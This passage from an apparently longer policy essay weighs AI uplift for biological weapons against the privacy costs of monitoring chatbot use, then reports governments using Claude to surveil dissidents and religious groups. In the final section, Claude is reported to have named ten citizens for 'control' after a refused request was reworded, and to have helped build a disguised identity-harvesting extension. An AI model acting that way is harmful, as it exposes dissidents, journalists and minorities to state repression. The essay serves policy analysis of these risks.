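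The partial results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have no effect or even reduce success, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

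Models help far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. One of the laboratory trial's authors, in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

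Much of the gap between these results probably comes from manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. A model can explain how to keep cells free of contamination, but the novice still has to do it. Laboratory robots could narrow the gap, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test of writing code to operate one. SecureBio also found that Sol beat every earlier model it had tried on three of four knowledge tests.

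The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and the companies treat their successors as more dangerous. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk. As a precaution, Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make known weapons capable of catastrophe, although it says this is not a firm finding. It does not think the model can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to create a new weapon. Biologists whom Anthropic asked to rate the model's help with catastrophic scenarios gave a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

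Experts may gain more from this help than novices do, because they can catch the mistakes. Anthropic's testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that the model had guessed. People who knew how to challenge the model corrected such errors, while others carried them forward. A model can also help a trained biologist work in a new speciality. Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with a skilled AI user, spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists.

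MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's evidence, points out that its judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Two of those three compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

The trend is still upward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November document on a similar planning exercise. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what the teams produced in 16 hours, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model mostly saved time on plans that were unlikely to work.

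How much would greater uplift raise the danger? In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Suppose that a share w of today's risk comes from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold, and that the rest of the risk would stay the same. Then

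(1 − w) + 5w = 2

which makes w a quarter. On these assumptions, monitoring that denied everyone the extra help would halve the risk in that future. The remaining half, from accidents and from attackers who manage without a model, would be just as large as it is today. The forecasters did not make this calculation, and their figure describes an association, but it gives a sense of how much a perfect checkpoint on AI could leave untouched.

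In biology, premise 1 (decisive gain) is most plausible for people who have some scientific training but lack a particular speciality. It is less plausible for complete novices, who lack hands-on laboratory skills, and for insiders and state programmes, who already have the expertise.

### Is usage monitoring itself mass surveillance?

More than a billion people use AI, and many tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. A classifier that scans all of these conversations scans the private thoughts of people whom nobody suspects. This can seem too broad to call a narrow alternative to surveillance, even though it covers only AI use. It may even be more intrusive than the panopticon in one respect, because people can describe to a chatbot fears and desires that no camera would show.

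The usual reply is that a program does the reading, and that for nearly every message no human ever learns what it contained. This is a real difference from a guard listening in, provided that a flag has few consequences. It would be wrong to think that flags fall only on suspicious people. At the 0.05 per cent rate of Anthropic's live trial, someone who sent ten messages a day would send 3,650 in a year. If every message carried the same risk, the chance of at least one flag would be

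1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵⁰

or about 84 per cent. In practice flags are concentrated among biologists and programmers, so most people would see fewer and a virologist many more. A provider that sent every flag to a human reader would therefore end up reading something from a large share of its regular users.

Providers can also limit what they look for. A classifier for biological weapons need not flag a confession of adultery. The case for monitoring only for catastrophic misuse depends on this limit, but companies already go well beyond it by also looking for fraud, propaganda and signs of violence. Some of that is plainly worthwhile, but public acceptance of monitoring to prevent mass murder does not imply acceptance of it for everything else.

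The limit on what the classifier flags is also easy to change. A government that controlled a provider could add a protest slogan to the classifier's written constitution, and nothing in the software would prevent it. A secret order to change the categories would expose every user at once, whereas an ordinary search warrant exposes one suspect.

Stored conversations create a further risk because other people can demand them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026.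 None of the users was a party to the case or under suspicion. Police can also seek stored conversations, as they do with email.

A short retention period reduces this risk but makes slow attacks harder to detect. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so a provider with a 30-day limit like the one Anthropic set for Fable 5 would hold at most a little over half of the records from such a project at any time. A running tally like Magnet's could cover the whole period. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds is stronger protection than a promise to delete, because a court can suspend the promise but can't make a provider hand over text it can't read.

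Some people object less to having conversations monitored than to having a private company do it. A provider can investigate a user and decide to ban or report them without a warrant, and usually without having to show the evidence. In the United States, the constitutional limits on searches bind the government but generally not companies. This lets providers react quickly, but officials could also obtain through a company's voluntary help what they could not search for themselves. If a law required companies to search, those limits might apply. The American law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look.

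Outside auditors could answer part of this objection. They could check which categories the classifiers cover, how often staff read conversations, how many users the company reports, and whether any government has asked for changes. Bostrom's structured transparency is a useful standard. Under it, for example, a company's safety staff should not be able to add a category or open a conversation without the consent of someone independent. OpenAI's planned system for zero data retention follows part of this idea, since the company would learn only the type and severity of a problem.

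With such limits, usage monitoring is much less intrusive than the panopticon, mainly because people can choose not to use a chatbot, whereas the panopticon would monitor them in any room. That choice will become harder to make as employers and public services build AI into everything they do. Attackers can opt out too, so making monitoring easier to avoid protects privacy but weakens the checkpoint.

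### Governments that used Claude to watch people

Population surveillance used to be expensive because people had to read the results. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups and once needed many teams of analysts. By 2026, it was a single office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. It compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, and each file had a place to list weaknesses that officials could exploit.

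Elsewhere in China, a user whom Anthropic links to the security services asked Claude for a weekly report on possible unrest. Claude refused, but after the user reworded the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. A state security bureau wrote a manual teaching its staff how to prompt the model.

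Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit had Claude analyse 155,216 Twitter posts, and the analysis identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-time guide but secretly collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of the software.

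The Malian platform described earlier comes closest to Bostrom's panopticon because it covers every mobile network in the country. It recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, flags those who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. At the operator's request, the developer removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The governments in these cases were looking for dissidents, journalists and minorities, not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". The cases support Bostrom's estimate that the technical barriers are falling, but they support his reservations more strongly.

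These operations also support the case for usage monitoring, because Anthropic found them by investigating how people used Claude. In June 2026 it stopped one commercial surveillance platform, aimed at people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, while the platform was still a pilot. But monitoring has the same limits against surveillance operators as against weapon-makers. Klein has seen some operators move to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

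These governments monitor critics to keep power, so better screening for biological weapons would give them no reason to stop. The trade in premise 5, usage monitoring in place of population surveillance, is possible only with a government that wants surveillance mainly to prevent catastrophe and would accept a narrower method if it worked.
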